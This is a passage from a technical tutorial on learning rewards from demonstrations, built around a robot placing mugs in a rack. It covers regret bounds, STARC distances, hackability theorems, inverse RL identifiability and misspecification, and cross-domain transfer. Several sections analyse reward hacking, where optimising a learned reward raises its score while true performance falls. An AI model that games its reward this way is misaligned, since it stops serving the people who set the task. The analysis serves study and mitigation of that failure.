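For the mug, reaching has a true reward of 5 and using the mat has 4, a gap of 1. With $e=0.4$, reaching scores at least 4.6 under the inferred reward and the mat at most 4.4, so the robot reaches. With $e=0.6$, reaching could score 4.4 and the mat 4.6. The robot would then use the mat, with a regret of 1, which is within the bound of 1.2. The robot is guaranteed to choose reaching as long as $e$ is less than half the gap.

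If training stops up to $\delta$ short of the best inferred return, the same argument gives a bound of $2e+\delta$. Reaching scores 4.6 and the mat scores 4.4, so if training can stop up to 0.3 short of the best return, the robot may learn to choose the mat.

The condition is difficult to meet for every policy because small errors at each step can add up over an attempt. If the robot receives a reward for each of 300 images, and all the errors have the same sign, keeping $e$ below 0.5 requires an error of less than 0.0017 per image. With discounting, the worst-case total error is the largest error per step times $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times that error at $\gamma=0.99$.

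Robots that practise in a learned simulator face a second source of error, which can grow faster. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies simulators whose next-state probabilities are off by at most $\delta$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The bound on how strongly the simulator and reality can disagree about two policies grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, from about $100\delta$ at $\gamma=0.9$ to about $10{,}000\delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

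### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing returns for every policy is impractical, and the plain distance between two rewards is misleading, as the rescaled mug returns showed. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues solve both problems with *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances. The calculation has three steps.

The first step removes shaping and next-state redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed reference policy $\pi$, compute the expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state, and replace the reward with

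$$c(r)(s,a,s')=\mathbb E_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\bigl[r(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr]$$

Two rewards give the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution. The second step divides by the length of the result, which removes scaling. The third measures the distance that remains:

$$d(r_1,r_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{c(r_1)}{\lVert c(r_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(r_2)}{\lVert c(r_2)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

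If a standardised reward is zero everywhere, the second step leaves it at zero. The factor of one half, which Skalse and Abate use, keeps the distance between 0 and 1.

The mug task can be treated as a single choice between reaching, the mat and the counter, with average true rewards of 5, 4 and 0. A reference policy that chooses at random averages 3, and subtracting that average gives standardised values of 2, 1 and −3. The table compares this standardised reward with four inferred ones. Its last column gives the largest loss in true reward from replacing one policy with another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high.

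| Inferred averages (reach, mat, counter) | STARC distance | Largest true loss, as a share of the range from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5, 3, 0 | 0.11 | 20% |
| 5, 8, 0 | 0.28 | 50% |
| −5, −4, 0 | 1 | 100% |

In the second row, a perfect optimiser would still reach and have no regret. The 20% comes from suboptimal policies. A policy that reaches 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the mug on the counter averages 3 under the inferred reward, the same as using the mat. Under the true reward it still averages 3, but the mat gets 4.

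The table illustrates two general properties. A distance is *sound* if a small value guarantees a small loss. Formally, there must be a constant $U$ such that, whenever $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(r_1,r_2)$$

With $r_1$ as the true reward and $r_2$ as the inferred one, this is a regret bound. A distance is *complete* if a large value always reflects a real danger. There must then be a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$ has a loss of at least

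$$L\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(r_1,r_2)$$

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each gives all policies the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has both properties when there are finitely many states and actions. Any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance by at most bounded factors. The constants depend on the task, so a distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one laboratory but harmful in another.

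They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an older measure that removes shaping but not redistribution. Distances estimated from samples were less exact. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 out of a maximum of 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the arm's rewards in the expected order. A larger obstacle for the mug robot is that calculating the distance requires the true reward, so it is useful only in theory and in experiments where somebody has written that reward down.

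### A high correlation and the worst possible choice

A laboratory without the true reward can ask people to rank some executions and measure how well the inferred returns agree with those rankings. Average agreement can be high even when the robot is about to fail.

Take 100 executions, each of which the robot can repeat at will. The inferred reward ranks them perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. The other 99 each move down one place. Spearman's correlation, which depends on the squared differences in rank, is

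$$1-\frac{6\,(99^2+99\cdot1^2)}{100\,(100^2-1)}\approx0.94$$

Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Of the 4,950 pairs, only the 99 that include the worst execution are in the wrong order, so the correlation is $0.98-0.02=0.96$, even though a robot that maximises this reward performs the worst execution every time.

With more executions, the correlations rise but the outcome is just as bad. For $n$ executions and the same mistake, Spearman's correlation is $1-6/(n+1)$ and Kendall's is $1-4/n$, so both exceed 0.99 at $n=1{,}000$.

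Optimisation can also succeed when the correlations are strongly negative. If the inferred reward keeps the best execution first but reverses the order of the other 99, the correlations are −0.94 and −0.96, yet a perfect optimiser has no regret. Neither correlation gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which is the part an optimiser chooses from.

The misplaced execution does more harm when the robot samples more executions. If the robot draws 8 of the 100 at random and repeats the one with the highest score, it picks the worst 8% of the time, and if it draws 32, it picks the worst 32% of the time. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) reports a similar pattern for learned simulators used to choose among trained policies. For a simulated walker, the regret of the top choice rose from 0.047 to 0.083 as the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies. But for a simulated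 runner, it fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001, so a wider search does harm only when the evaluator scores a bad option too highly.

### Low training error and high regret

The same problem affects the error that a learning algorithm minimises. Suppose that in one of 100 scored training attempts, the robot drops the mug into the rack from a height. The mug usually breaks, so this behaviour has a true average of 1, but the inferred reward gives it 7. If the other 99 scores are exact, the average error is 0.06. The robot then drops every mug from a height, because 7 is higher than the 5 for reaching, and its regret is 4.

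Training made dropping more common, from 1% of the data to 100% of the robot's attempts. If no policy can make any behaviour more than $K$ times as common as it is in the data, the error in expected return is at most $K$ times the average training error. Here $K$ is 100, so the bound is $100\times0.06=6$, exactly the error in the score for dropping. The bound keeps $e$ below 0.5 only if the training error is below 0.005. If only one attempt in 10,000 showed the drop, the same mistake would add only 0.0006 to the training error, so the training error could stay below 0.005 despite the mistake.

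*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which optimising a reward with that error can produce high regret. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that this happens because optimising a learned reward shifts the distribution of behaviour away from the data.

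One response is to update the reward as the policy's behaviour shifts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains a reward for language models, giving more weight to the examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting adds no information about behaviour that the data doesn't contain.

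### Why almost every imperfect reward can be hacked

*Reward hacking* means raising the inferred return while the true return stagnates or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders:

$$J(\pi)<J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\hat J(\pi)>\hat J(\pi')$$

An unhackable reward never reverses the true reward's ordering of two policies, but it may tie policies that the true reward ranks differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, no useful reward simplifies the true one by adding such ties. If two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they order all policies identically, so they differ only in the ways that the policy-order theorem allows.

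The reason is geometric. In the mug task, a policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are reaching, the mat and the counter, and its position gives the probability of each. Both returns are linear on the triangle, so each is constant along straight lines. Through any point inside the triangle there is one such line for each return. If the two lines cross, they form four wedges around the point, and a small step into either of two opposite wedges raises one return and lowers the other. The policies before and after that step are then in opposite orders under the two rewards. If the lines coincide, the two rewards give either the same order for all policies or exactly the reverse.

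The same argument applies to longer tasks if we replace the probabilities with how often a policy takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a solid region in a many-dimensional space, and the returns are linear in them.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive, because only a reward equivalent to the true one up to scaling can meet it. The theorem also does not show whether a robot will find a reversed pair, or whether the reversal matters. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since a behaviour with a low inferred return and a high true return does little harm if the robot never comes across it.

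Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimisation goes wrong. They trained policies on imperfect rewards in grid worlds and random tasks, gradually increasing the optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell.

The triangle shows how this happens. Suppose the inferred averages are 5, 8 and 0, and the policy starts by choosing at random, which gives a true return of 3. The steepest way to raise the inferred return is to shift probability away from the counter, mostly to the mat. This also raises the true return, which reaches 4.38 when the counter's probability falls to zero. The policy is now at the edge of the triangle, and the only way to raise the inferred return further is to move along the edge towards the mat. This raises the inferred return from 6.85 to 8 but lowers the true return from 4.38 to 4.

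### What changes when the robot has fewer policies

If the variety of possible policies causes the trouble, allowing fewer of them may help, depending on which ones remain.

Keeping only near-optimal policies doesn't prevent reversals, and neither does keeping only nearly deterministic ones. Both sets still contain a small solid region, where crossing lines cause reversals as they do elsewhere. If "near-optimal" refers to the true reward, reversals among near-optimal policies involve only small differences in true return, but the robot can only check the inferred reward.

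A finite list of policies is different because it can't include every mixture of them. Suppose the robot can only reach, use the mat or leave the mug on the counter, without mixing these policies. A reward of 10 for a mug in the rack and 0 otherwise averages 5, 0 and 0 for the three policies, respectively. It ties the mat with the counter but doesn't reverse the true order of any pair, so it is unhackable on this list. If the robot can mix policies, the reward becomes hackable. Reaching 70% of the time and otherwise leaving the mug on the counter scores 3.5 under both rewards, while using the mat scores 0 under the inferred reward and 4 under the true one.

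Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is some unhackable reward that is neither indifferent nor equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so it cannot tie some policies without tying them all.

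The theorem shows that a safe reward exists, but a learned reward may not be safe. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the attic is worth 1 and the other two are worth 2 together.

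Another option is to limit how far the robot optimises. Karwowski and colleagues stop training when the inferred return gained per unit of movement falls below a threshold, which they calculate from an upper limit on the angle between the standardised rewards. In the triangle, the angle is about 33 degrees and the threshold is about 3.1. The gain is 5.7 on the way to the edge and 2.1 along it, so training stops at the edge, with a true average of 4.38 instead of 4. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because training has to stop early enough to be safe for every true reward within the assumed angle. If the real angle is larger than the limit, true return is no longer guaranteed not to fall.

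A third option is to keep the robot close to behaviour that the data covers, which lowers $K$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that recent regret guarantees for learned rewards either assume coverage or depend on deliberately choosing which examples to collect. Fluri and colleagues find that penalising departures from a reference policy doesn't remove the mismatch between training error and regret. In the mug robot's case, the kitchen video shows no dropped mug and no mug on a mat, so no finite $K$ covers those outcomes, and a perfect fit to the video puts no limit on the error in their scores.

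## What a demonstration leaves open about the reward

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits the kitchen video and would fit any further footage. It is the extreme case of *partial identifiability*, in which several rewards explain the same data equally well.

The earliest algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning excluded the zero reward with a tie-breaking rule. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, these algorithms chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin. Suppose returns must lie between 0 and 10. The widest margin comes from assigning 10 to a mug in the rack and 0 to a mug on either the mat or the floor. This tie between the mat and the floor comes from the rule, not the video. Because of it, a robot whose worn gripper succeeds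 three times in ten would keep reaching for the rack, although the mat is the better choice.

### Three models of how people act on a reward

How much a demonstration reveals about the reward depends on the behaviour model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the three models that most algorithms use. The *optimality* model assumes that the person only takes actions with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

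The *Boltzmann-rational* model allows mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

This is the noisy judge's formula applied to actions, and a larger $\beta$ again means fewer mistakes.

The *maximum causal entropy* model assumes that the person maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. The formula for $\pi$ stays the same, but a "soft" value replaces $Q^*$:

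$$Q^H(s,a)=\mathbb E\Bigl[r(s,a,S')+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^H(S',a')}\Bigr]$$

The logarithm grows with the number of good actions available in the next state, so a person modelled with maximum causal entropy favours states with several good ways to continue. Suppose the person can approach the rack from the left, which allows one way to finish, worth 5, or from the right, which allows two, each worth 4.5. With $\beta=1$ and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person goes left 62% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the right side has a value of $4.5+\ln 2\approx5.19$, so the person goes right 55% of the time, even though finishing from the left is worth more.

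Now suppose we know the person's whole policy, meaning the exact probability of every action. The person can put the mug in the rack, put it on the mat or leave it on the counter. We can compare two rewards that differ only in the values they give the last two options.

| Returns (rack, mat, counter) | Optimal person | Boltzmann-rational person, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 94.7%, 4.7%, 0.6% |
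| 10, 0, 4 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 94.7%, 0.6%, 4.7% |

We can infer the difference from the Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes, because the odds of choosing one action over another give the gap between the actions' values, as they did for the noisy judge. For a single decision like this one, the maximum causal entropy model gives the same percentages.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and that the same holds for maximum causal entropy policies. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies under the demonstration's dynamics and discount, so a fully known policy of either kind determines that ranking. More data can't remove the ambiguity from shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out for rewards that depend on states and actions.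 If the reward depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a certain condition, behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant.

Optimal behaviour reveals much less about the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from lucky cases, it does not determine how the reward ranks policies in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions. One such lucky case is a person who uses both the rack and the mat but never the counter. The rack and the mat must then be equally good and the counter worse, which determines the order of all policies.

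Even the set of optimal policies is certain only if the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Someone who always uses the left half of the rack may value the right half just as much or not at all.

### When the best option is out of reach

Each of the two rewards in the table could fit an ordinary laboratory. In one, the mat is there for wet mugs, and leaving a mug on the counter is a nuisance. In the other, the mat has to stay dry, so the counter is the better place for a mug when the rack is out of reach. A person who can always reach the rack behaves the same way under both rewards.

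Suppose the robot's rack is on a shelf that its arm can't reach. Under the first reward it should use the mat, and under the second it should leave the mug alone. The demonstration supports both choices equally, and the robot loses 4 points if it chooses wrongly, which is the most it can lose here. Choosing by a fair coin toss limits the expected loss to 2 points under either reward, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues with the same structure: if nothing constrains the reward, then for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

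Even if the gripper can sometimes reach the rack, a success rate below 40% makes the mat the best choice under one reward and the counter the best choice under the other.

A robot that can copy the result avoids the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result by Abbeel and Ng from 2004 for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as "mug in the rack" and "mug on the mat". Let $\mu(\pi)$ list how much of each feature a policy accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. Then

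$$J(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

where $w$ holds the weights. A robot whose feature totals match the person's has the same expected return as the person, whatever the weights are. It can imitate without identifying the reward. Once the gripper can't match those totals, the choice among the remaining policies depends on the weights that the demonstration left open.

Some researchers therefore keep every reward that fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach with several imperfect demonstrators. For our one optimal person, the set contains every reward that satisfies

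$$r_{\text{rack}}\ge r_{\text{mat}},\qquad r_{\text{rack}}\ge r_{\text{counter}}$$

No inequality compares the mat with the counter, so the video leaves open which has the higher reward. Another hundred videos of mugs going into the rack would only repeat the same two inequalities. A video of the person facing a full rack would add a new one between the two. The next section covers the benefit of combining several environments.

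### From a whole policy to one video

The policy-order result for noisy people assumes that the exact probabilities of their choices are known, but a video shows only one trajectory. A video of the mug going into the rack has a probability of 94.7% under both rewards in the table, so it favours neither. Only a video of one of the rarer choices can help distinguish them, and there is a one-in-three chance that 20 videos contain none. If the person deletes the takes that went wrong, even a large collection may lack the mistakes needed to infer the reward with a noisy model.

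Even unlimited footage of an optimal person would not fully determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that such footage reveals the policy only in the states the person visits. In other states, the reward can take any value that doesn't make leaving the demonstrated route worthwhile. If the rack is worth 10, the mat could be worth anything up to 10. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for continuous states and actions under a noisy model, where the reward can be determined only up to shaping and changes to the reward for things the demonstrator never does.

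Observation-only data also hides what the person was trying to do. The probability of seeing the next state $s'$ adds up all the actions that could have led to it:

$$\Pr(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Suppose a video ends with the mug on the mat. A person aiming for the mat always gets it there, while a person aiming for the rack fumbles it onto the mat one time in five. If the two aims were equally likely beforehand, there is still a one-in-six chance that the person wanted the rack. A record of the person's actions could show which one they were aiming for. Effort can also be unclear, because a full mug and an empty one can look identical from the side. The images then don't show whether the person chose an easy movement or put up with a tiring one.

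The demonstration also leaves open which features of the result mattered. Suppose the person puts a blue mug in the left half of the rack, but the laboratory has a green mug and a rack whose left half is full.

| Reward that fits the video | What it favours in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| 10 for this blue mug in the rack | Nothing in particular |
| 10 for any mug in the rack | Putting the green mug on the right |
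| 10 for a mug in the left half | Making room on the left first |
| 10 for a mug no longer on the counter | Anything that moves it, including dropping it on the floor |

All four rewards give the video the highest possible score. Most people would immediately choose the second because of what they know about kitchens, but the robot would have to get that knowledge from a source other than the video.

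### The options the person had

A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheap packet, which contains more peanuts, will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

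In their model, the person chooses from a set $C_H$, and the robot interprets the choice as if it came from a set $C_R$. The probability of a choice $c$ under reward $r$ is

$$\Pr(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta G_r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta G_r(c')}}$$

where $G_r(c)$ is the return of $c$ under $r$. An error in $C$ changes the denominator, and with it the rewards that seem likely.

Suppose the kitchen rack is full of plates, just outside the picture. The person can choose only between the mat, worth 4, and the counter, worth 0, and picks the mat. A robot that assumes the choice was between the rack and the mat will infer that the mat is better than the rack, the reverse of the truth. A robot that assumes the counter was also an option still misjudges the rack but correctly learns that the mat is better than the counter.

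Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids, where an agent crosses patches of lava to reach a goal and loses reward with every step. A simulated person chose the best path from a restricted set, and the robot inferred the weights on lava and time. They measured regret, the true return the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The median regret was 0 across 24 trials for every type of error, so a wrong list of options often did no harm.

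The exceptions could be severe. When the robot's list contained all of the person's real options plus a better path that the person lacked, regret averaged 0.23. When the list included the better path but left out some of the real options, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one trial. In the worst cases, the person's path was the worst on the robot's list. The person had chosen between two bad paths and taken the one with slightly less lava, but the robot inferred that they wanted to walk a long way through lava.

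In a fifth grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava altogether. That mistake alone produced a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because leaving out options the person really had did the most damage. In their trials, including extra options was harmless on average if the best option was really available to the person. It can do harm when the extra option is better than any the person had, such as a rack full of plates. Most of the choice sets were drawn at random, so the averages don't show how often real people and robots would run into the bad cases.

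Some mismatches are at least easy to detect. If a robot assumes that people, like its own gripper, can move only one pen at a time, a video of someone grabbing the whole bunch shows a choice that is impossible under that assumption. The robot can then stop relying on its inference and fall back on a safe policy.

### When the behaviour model is wrong

Even if an algorithm considers the right options, it may assume the wrong link between reward and behaviour. The person who chooses the rack, mat and counter 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6% of the time has a true $\beta$ of 0.5. An algorithm that assumes $\beta=0.25$ will infer returns of 20, 8 and 0 instead of 10, 4 and 0. This doubles the gaps between returns but doesn't change the order of the policies.

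Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about $\beta$ if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly. Suppose someone chooses the rack 90% of the time and the mat and the counter 5% of the time each, whatever the options are worth. With $\beta=0.5$, the algorithm infers that the rack is 5.8 points better than the other two, which it rates as equal. The inferred reward identifies the best option, but it doesn't show whether the mat or the counter is better, which matters when the rack is out of reach.

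The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust to error if the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies. It then works for anyone who takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability. The maximum causal entropy person who approaches from the right 55% of the time does not meet this condition, so an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly infer that the right side is better. The optimality model is not robust to any error, even when only the optimal policies matter.

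Impatience is another source of error. Suppose the rack is worth 10 and the mat is worth 4, but the rack takes five steps longer, and the person discounts by 0.8 per step. When they choose, the rack is worth only $10\times0.8^5\approx3.3$ to them, so they take the mat. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that the rack is worth at most 4.2.

Skalse and Abate prove that with any of the three models, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount or dynamics can make the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards about half its maximum, provided that actions affect what happens next. This is the worst case over all possible rewards, and prior knowledge can rule out some of those rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a reward known to be given for only one transition, where a wrong discount no longer changes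 which policies are optimal.

A similar caution applies to Skalse and Abate's result about small errors in the observed policy. They prove that for any continuous behaviour model, a tiny error can almost completely reverse the inferred reward, but the proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between the options. If two options differ by 0.01 points and $\beta=0.5$, the person picks the better one 50.1% of the time, and misreading that as 49.9% reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate consider rewards with such small differences unlikely.

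Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models of people can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Better models are therefore worth building, even though the theorems rule out a guarantee.

### Can behaviour reveal both the goal and the competence?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't learn a better model from the same videos as the reward without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

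For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner maps the reward to $\pi$, because a planner can ignore its input and always return $\pi$. A person who puts a mug in the rack may want it there and be good at getting it there, may want it smashed but consistently choose the wrong actions, or may want nothing and be following a routine. All three explanations can predict the same behaviour in every kitchen, so filming more kitchens wouldn't distinguish between them.

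The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Take any sensible pair $(p,R)$ and define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The opposite pair fits equally well, and its program is only a few symbols longer because of the minus signs. A preference for simpler programs therefore can't reliably distinguish wanting the mug in the rack from wanting the reverse.

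They also construct explanations that are close to the simplest possible. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns $\pi$. Another gives a point for every action that agrees with $\pi$ and assumes a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate $\pi$, and these two contain almost nothing beyond that.

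Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated. They support this with the amount of detail in human biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate or wine. But a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one that generates complicated behaviour, so this argument is weaker than the one about minus signs. The sign problem remains even if the sensible explanation is the simplest.

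Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. One such assumption is that a demonstration shows the task done well, which rules out the possibility that the person wants to smash mugs but is bad at it. This assumption doesn't rule out the reward for agreeing with $\pi$, because the person does that perfectly. Ruling out that reward takes a second assumption, for example that only the final positions of objects matter.

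Labelled data can replace some of these assumptions. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a model on simulated robot tasks with known rewards to learn how behaviour relates to reward. The model could then infer a reward for picking up and placing an object from gestures that only reached towards the goal. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, and robots trained on the true rewards scored 0.90. The method also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, because the training examples showed how their errors related to the goal. However, new demonstrators must behave like those in the training data, and some of the inferred rewards were hackable when the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go.

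With enough data and a flexible enough model, the method's inferred reward approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour. If the mat was the better fallback in nine out of ten otherwise similar training tasks, the average of our two rewards is 10, 3.6 and 0.4. A robot that can't reach the rack will then use the mat, which is the wrong choice in a laboratory where the mat has to stay dry.

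## Carrying a reward over to a different body, scene and dynamics

So far, the person in the kitchen and the robot have mostly had the same options to choose from. In practice, the reward is inferred in one setting and used in another, and whether it still works depends on what differs between them. Moving the camera changes only what the robot sees, but replacing a hand with a gripper changes what can happen.

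### Is it still the same task?

Suppose only the viewpoint differs. Every state then has one picture from the kitchen shelf and another from the laboratory camera. Let $\phi$ turn a laboratory picture into the kitchen picture of the same state. If $r$ scores kitchen pictures correctly, then

$$\hat r(o)=r(\phi(o))$$

gives each execution the return it would have had in the kitchen, so the trajectory order and the policy order both survive. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, describe two viewpoints of the same behaviour as decision problems whose states and actions correspond one to one. The correspondence breaks down only where one camera sees something that the other can't. Learning $\phi$ may be difficult, but nobody doubts that the task is the same. The same goes for a repainted wall or a kettle in the background.

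When the objects change, the definition of success has to cover both settings. "The mug stands upright and only the rack supports it" applies to a rack with pegs and to one with slots, while "the handle hangs on the third peg" applies only to the one with pegs. If the laboratory mug is too wide for every slot, the task can't succeed there, and someone has to decide whether the mat is an acceptable substitute for the rack.

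Kim and colleagues treat a task as a label, such as "walking", and note that two humanoids with different bodies need different reward functions for it. A reward for the angle of the person's elbow is undefined for a gripper on a sliding rail, but a reward for where the mug ends up applies to any body that can move a mug. In a dance, the movement itself is the task, so someone has to decide which of the robot's movements correspond to the person's.

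### Matching two decision problems

Kim and colleagues work out when good behaviour in one body translates into good behaviour in another. They use a map $\phi$ from the robot's states to the person's and a map $\psi$ from the robot's actions to the person's. A state and action form an optimal pair if some optimal policy takes that action in that state. The maps are a *reduction* of the robot's problem to the person's if they preserve two properties.

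The first is optimality. If a robot pair maps to an optimal pair for the person, it must be optimal for the robot too:

$$(\phi(s),\psi(a))\ \text{optimal for the person}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad(s,a)\ \text{optimal for the robot}$$

Every state and action in the person's optimal pairs must also have at least one counterpart on the robot's side.

The other property is the dynamics. Kim and colleagues assume that each action has one certain outcome, so $P(s,a)$ is simply the next state. For pairs that map to the person's optimal ones, acting and then translating must give the same result as translating and then acting:

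$$\phi\bigl(P_{\text{robot}}(s,a)\bigr)=P_{\text{person}}\bigl(\phi(s),\psi(a)\bigr)$$

For example, the robot may be able to hold the mug by its handle or by its rim. Both states can map to the person's "mug in hand" if both grips work equally well for placing the mug in the rack. If a mug held by the rim doesn't fit between the slots, the maps translate a bad robot action into a good human one, so they are not a reduction.

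Two problems are *alignable* if either one reduces to the other. Kim and colleagues prove that if the robot's problem reduces to the person's, then, under a further technical assumption, the robot can act optimally by using the person's optimal policy. The robot translates its state into the person's, finds the person's optimal action there, and takes any of its own actions that maps to it.

The same maps also yield a reward, which gives the robot one point for each step that translates into an optimal step for the person and zero for any other step. A robot that earns every point behaves optimally. However, the reward does little to rank policies that miss some points, because the robot misses the same single point whether it pauses or drops the mug.

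Kim and colleagues also consider a person with more joints than the robot. If the task needs only movements that the robot can make, many human postures can map to a single robot state, and a match exists. If the task needs joints that only the person has, there is no match, but the robot couldn't do the task anyway.

In this case, the reduction runs from the person to the robot, opposite to the direction in the theorem. It guarantees that the robot's optimal steps correspond to optimal human steps, but not the reverse. Suppose the person can lift the mug or slide it along the counter equally well, while the gripper can lift it but jams when sliding it. The two problems may still be alignable, but a video of the person sliding the mug translates into the wrong robot action.

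Assuming that outcomes are certain is also a serious restriction, because a reach that succeeds half the time has no single next state. The natural extension would require the robot to reach each translated state with the same probability as the person. A person who gets the mug into the rack 99 times in 100 and a gripper that manages it 50 times would fail this test, although both are doing the same task. They should fail it, because a robot with a success rate below 40% shouldn't copy the person at all.

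### Where the maps come from

A laboratory has to learn the maps from data. Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of other tasks that both bodies have performed, such as walking and jumping. Each extra task tends to rule out some maps that fitted the earlier tasks. Their algorithm runs the translated policy on the robot and translates the robot's transitions into the person's states. It adjusts the maps until these transitions resemble the person's own, while the robot still performs the tasks well. The two sets of demonstrations don't have to be synchronised, but the demonstrator's actions must be known.

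Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, learn a map from states alone. They point out that a map trained only to make translated transitions look realistic can shuffle the states and still reproduce the right statistics. Adding a reverse map and requiring a round trip to end where it began removes some of these errors. But the round trip also succeeds if one map sends the start of a task to its end and the other sends it back. They therefore also require matched states to be equally close to the task's completion.

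Both methods need a library of tasks that the demonstrator and the robot have each performed. Here there is only one task performed by the person in the kitchen, with no robot performance matched to it.

### A perfect match in the wrong direction

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, do without the library. They compare distances within each setting, so they never need to measure the distance between a human posture and a robot posture. If two moments are far apart in the demonstration, the matching moments in the robot's attempt should also be far apart. The mismatch is the squared Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

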